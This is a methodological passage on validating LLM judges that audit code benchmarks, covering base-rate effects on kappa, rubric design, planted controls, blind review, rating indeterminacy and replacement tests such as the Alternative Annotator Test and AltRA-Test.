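Thakur and colleagues replaced kappa with a similar measure, Scott's pi, because of theoretical objections to kappa, but pi also depends on the base rate. For the judge in the table, pi falls from 0.52 to 0.28 as the base rate drops from 25% to 5%. Thakur and colleagues also found that judges that agreed with people on more than 90% of answers could still give a model a score more than ten points from the human one, so a correction can still be needed when raw agreement is high.

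The same effect can mislead maintainers who audit a benchmark repeatedly. If they repair most of the defects and run the same judge again, its kappa will probably fall, even if its recall and specificity haven't changed.

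## How to design the manual review

Every estimate of a judge's accuracy depends on labels from people, and people who review code often disagree. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured this at Google in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. Three reviewers judged whether each of 52 patches, covering five bugs, properly fixed its bug. All 52 had passed the test that exposed the bug. The reviewers' agreement was low, with a Fleiss's kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.31.

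A good review has to reveal the reviewers' mistakes as well as the model's. The order of the steps matters because a team can't add some of them later. For example, reviewers who have seen the model's verdict can no longer judge the item without knowing it.

### Write the criteria first

In Shi and colleagues' first test, each reviewer wrote their own rubric, a list of what a valid fix must do, and judged patches with it. The reviewers then judged the same patches again with someone else's rubric. Agreement was higher between two people using the same rubric (kappa between 0.53 and 0.84) than between one person's judgments under two different rubrics (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49), so the choice of rubric seems to have mattered more than the choice of reviewer.

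The team then wrote shared rubrics from a template that covers the cause of the bug, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. Three new reviewers used the rubrics on the same 52 patches and reached a kappa of 0.66. The improvement was large, but five bugs are too few to show how much a shared rubric usually helps.

A shared rubric can also lead all the reviewers to make the same mistake. For the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted rubrics for 50 bugs, and people had to edit 44 of them. They removed unnecessary demands from 31 and loosened ten that were too close to the reference fix. Reviewers who followed those ten drafts would have rejected correct patches, just as an overly strict test does.

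The criteria for a benchmark audit should state what a solver can reasonably find out from the files, how serious a fault must be to count, and when reviewers should answer "cannot tell". A pilot on a few dozen items will expose missing rules. After changing the criteria, the team should start again on new items, because the pilot labels follow the old rules.

### Tune on one set and validate on another

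A team that tries several prompts and reports the best score will usually overstate the judge's accuracy. Suppose five prompts all have a true recall of 60%, and the team tests each on 20 defects. If the prompts make independent mistakes, the best one will find 14 or 15 of the defects on average, for an apparent recall of about 72%. The team should choose the prompt on one set of items, stop changing it, and measure its accuracy on another set.

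The set used to tune the prompt and the set used to validate it shouldn't share closely related items. For example, the 115 patches in Shi and colleagues' main experiment came from 48 bugs, and a prompt tuned on one patch may do unusually well on another for the same bug. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the validation results, it needs a new validation set.

### Draw the sample and plant controls

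The sample should include flagged and unflagged items, chosen at random within each group, because only the unflagged ones can reveal defects the judge missed. Reviewers should receive them in one shuffled list that doesn't show which items the judge flagged. Otherwise they would have reason to expect defects in the flagged items, as the engineers in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro did.

The list should also contain planted controls, which are items whose correct verdict the organisers already know. They can make a defective control by changing an answer key, undoing a maintainer's repair, or deleting an assertion so that a wrong solution passes. A sound control could be a task whose grader has accepted several different correct solutions and rejected a range of wrong ones.

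The controls measure the reviewers' own error rates. If reviewers find 16 of 20 planted defects, their recall is about 80%, though with so few controls it could be anywhere from 56% to 94%. The sound controls show how often they raise false alarms. Each type of defect needs its own controls, because someone who spots every wrong answer key may still miss overly strict tests. The organisers should exclude all the controls when estimating the benchmark's defect rate.

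OpenAI's 2024 reviewers had to pass a qualifying test, but this measures performance only at the start. Human evaluators can get tired and lose concentration, as He et al. note. Controls spread throughout the review would show whether accuracy falls in later sessions.

Planted defects may be easier to find than natural ones, which would make reviewers look more accurate than they are. They can also inflate the judge's score, because a model may remember a defect that maintainers have publicly documented. Planting new defects in unpublished items avoids the memory problem.

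### Let reviewers decide before they see the verdict

Shi and colleagues' reviewers worked independently and couldn't see the judge's answers. This matters because a persuasive explanation can change a reviewer's mind, as it did when SWE-sweep's reviewers read the models' reasoning. The judge would then look more accurate only because reviewers had copied its answers.

The judge's reasoning may still include something the reviewers missed. After the reviewers submit their verdicts, the organisers can show them this reasoning and record a second verdict separately. They should do this for every item, including those where the judge and the reviewer agree. SWE-sweep's second round left those out.

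A model can still influence reviewers when its verdicts are hidden. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the rubrics and also served as the judge. People corrected the drafts, but any mistake they missed could have misled the judge and the reviewers in the same way.

### Require evidence for both answers

A reviewer who calls an item defective should name the fault and cite the line or sentence that shows it. If possible, they should also supply a solution that the grader misjudges, so that others can run it. Two reviewers who both answer "defective" but describe unrelated faults haven't really agreed.

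An approval needs evidence too, such as a list of the requirements the reviewer compared with the tests, so that approving an item isn't quicker than rejecting it.

Hamel Husain, who writes about evaluating AI products, recommends having one domain expert answer yes or no and explain each answer in detail, because several experts may apply different standards (summarized in Willison 2024, *30th October 2024*). This makes sense for a product with one clear owner, but in a benchmark audit, a second opinion is one of the few ways to notice that the expert has overlooked something.

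### Settle disputes, but keep the original votes

In Shi and colleagues' main experiment, three reviewers judged each of the 115 patches using the edited rubrics. They were unanimous on 81 and settled the other 34 by discussion. The table below counts invalid patches as positive, while the paper counts valid ones as positive, so the paper's recall of 0.93 appears in the table as specificity. The table's last row is calculated from the published results.

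| Patches | Recall | Specificity | Verdicts right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 115 | 69% | 93% | 78% | 0.57 |
| 81 unanimous | 83% | 94% | 88% | 0.75 |
| 34 disputed | 44% | 89% | 56% | 0.22 |

Dropping the disputed patches overstates the judge's recall, raising it from 69% to 83%, because the judge accepted 14 of the 25 disputed patches that the reviewers finally called invalid. The judge was right on 56% of the disputed patches, while rejecting them all without reading them would have been right on 74%.

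A disputed patch can still have a correct answer. In 15 of the 34 disputes, a reviewer had overlooked a requirement in the rubric, so those patches belong in the test even though they were hard to review. Another nine disputes were about whether to accept unnecessary changes, which a clear rule could settle. Only eight came from ambiguity in the rubric, and the last two were about whether the code was correct.

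The final labels on disputed patches are still less certain than the unanimous labels, and some of the judge's apparent errors may be the reviewers' mistakes. The best solution is to report all three rows. The kappa of 0.75 measures how well the judge does on clear cases, while 0.57 is closer to what a user should expect on a similar mix of patches.

Discussion also lets a confident reviewer talk the others into a mistake. An adjudicator who hasn't voted on the item or seen the judge's verdict could decide instead. The adjudicator should record whether the dispute came from an oversight, an unclear rule or a real difference in interpretation, because each needs a different remedy.

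### When more than one label is defensible

Some disputes remain after everyone has read the evidence. For example, the instructions may support two readings, and the tests may be fair under one but too strict under the other. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from "cannot tell", where the reviewer lacks the information or expertise to decide.

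Reviewers usually have to choose one label per task, which hides whether they think the other label is also reasonable. Suppose that for one task, 60% of reviewers think only "sound" is reasonable and 40% think only "defective" is. For a second task, 20% think only "sound" is reasonable and 80% think either label is, and half of that 80% choose each one. Both tasks get 60% of votes for "sound" and 40% for "defective", but the share of reviewers who consider "defective" reasonable is 40% for the first task and 80% for the second.

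Guerdan and colleagues therefore recommend collecting response sets, in which each reviewer selects every label that could reasonably apply. The judge does the same, ideally over several runs. For each label, the evaluator subtracts the share of the judge's runs that selected it from the share of reviewers who did, and squares the difference. The evaluator then averages the squared differences. If 80% of reviewers and 50% of the runs select "defective", the squared difference for that label is 0.3², or 0.09.

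Requiring a single rating per item can favour the wrong judge because people and models may choose differently when several ratings are reasonable. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets, which include every rating a reviewer considers reasonable.

How closely a model appears to match people's judgments can depend on assumptions about their answers. Guerdan and colleagues analyzed data on toxic comments that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer, so they had to assume how many people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". If none would have, Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people's filtering decisions 61% of the time and Mistral Small 6%. If 30% would have, Mistral Small matched them 84% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55%.

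For a yes-or-no audit, a simple solution is to add the option "either verdict is defensible" and tell reviewers to choose it whenever both are reasonable. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with a fully specified question was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings per item without a fully specified question. The maintainers can then decide how to handle the items marked "either verdict is defensible". For example, they might rewrite an ambiguous task's instructions but not count it as a definite defect.

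### Testing whether a judge can replace a reviewer

The Alternative Annotator Test, from Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, compares a judge with individual reviewers instead of a single correct label. It needs at least three reviewers and usually 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one reviewer. On each item, compare how well the judge and that reviewer agree with the remaining reviewers.
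2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the reviewer, and the share on which the reviewer does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly greater than the reviewer's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects how much cheaper the judge is, and Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowd workers.
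4. Repeat this for every reviewer, correcting for the number of tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

Suppose reviewers A and B call an item defective, C calls it sound, and the judge calls it defective. When C is left out, the judge agrees with both remaining reviewers and C agrees with neither, so the judge wins. When A is left out, A and the judge each agree with B but not with C, so they tie.

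When defects are rare, the standard version can pass a judge that never finds one. Suppose 10 of 100 items are defective and all three experts label every item correctly. A judge that approves everything ties with each expert on 90 items and loses on 10. It trails each expert by 10 percentage points, so with an allowance of 20 points it passes the test against all three.

Calderon and colleagues recognise this problem and offer a correction that gives each label equal total weight. The ten defective items then count as much as the 90 sound ones, the judge's disadvantage grows to 50 points, and the judge fails. But the 100 weighted items provide only about as much statistical information as 36 equally weighted ones. An audit of a benchmark with few defects should use the correction and include more defective items.

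*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people review every item. It repeatedly samples items with at least three human labels each, then replaces one label per item with the judge's. The judge passes if this increases disagreement by no more than a set margin, about 10% by default. The measure of agreement corrects for chance, which makes it harder for a judge to pass just by repeating the most common label. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2.

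In their experiments, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%). With the best of several prompts for each combination, judges passed in 47%. Some of that increase could come from picking the highest of several noisy results.

Both tests suit items where reviewers broadly share a standard and make occasional mistakes. Response sets are better for items with two defensible labels, because the ideal judge in Calderon and colleagues' test always gives the majority's answer. The majority can also be wrong, and a judge that finds a defect all three reviewers missed loses the comparison on that item. Calderon and colleagues allow for giving better reviewers more weight, and it would be sensible to base the weights on reviewers' results on planted controls.

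### When to repeat the check

A new model, prompt or type of item can change the judge's error rates, so each calls for another check. Calderon and colleagues found that models could replace reviewers in judging the colours of skin lesions but struggled to judge their shapes in the same images. Similarly, a judge that can find incorrect answer keys may be poor at finding low-coverage tests.

After a minor change, the team can first run the judge on a stored set of controls. A drop in recall is a good reason to stop. If the team has used those controls to adjust the prompt, a stable score is less reassuring, and the team should also review some new items.

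### How accurate the judge needs to be

In triage, people check every flag before anyone changes the benchmark, so the acceptable number of false alarms depends on how many hours the reviewers have. But triage doesn't show that unflagged items are sound. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, 22 of the 63 patches the judge accepted were invalid.

Automatic removal needs high precision on the benchmark in question. Shi and colleagues' judge was right about 49 of the 52 patches it rejected, a precision of 94%, and they suggest using it to filter out invalid patches. That precision depends on the high share of invalid patches, 62%. If only 10% were invalid, the same recall and specificity would give a precision of about 53%, and nearly half of the removals would be mistakes. Those mistakes could also make the benchmark easier if the judge tends to flag difficult items. Before turning on automatic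 removal, the team should set a minimum precision and check a random sample of the items the judge would remove.

A less accurate judge can be used to estimate a defect rate for publication if the review measures the judge's errors on a random sample of the same benchmark. Reviewers' errors matter more for a published rate than for triage. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, reviewer error often had little effect on which judge ranked best but a large effect on the estimated share of positive cases. A judge can pass a replacement test and still consistently miss more defects than the reviewers do, so passing isn't enough to support a published rate.

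### What a report should disclose

Calderon and colleagues recommend describing the reviewers and their training, reporting how well they agreed, and explaining the choice of ε. A report on a benchmark audit should also include:

- the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings, and the files and tools it could use
- the criteria, any changes made after the pilot, and which verdict counts as positive
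- the number of prompts tried, and how the team separated the tuning and validation items
- the number of flagged and unflagged items, how many of each people reviewed, and how the team chose them
- any role the reviewers had in building the benchmark, and the time they spent on each item
- what reviewers could see before their first verdict, and how many changed their verdict after seeing the judge's
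- the reviewers' results on planted defects and planted sound items
- the original votes, the reasons for disputes, and who settled them
- the number of correct flags, false alarms, missed defects and correct approvals, for all items and for the unanimous ones alone
- the share of correct flags that named the real defect, with results for each type of defect
- the number of "cannot tell", "either is defensible" and missing verdicts, and how the scoring treated them
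- the confidence intervals, the method behind them, and whether the results are meant to support triage, automatic removal or a published defect rate
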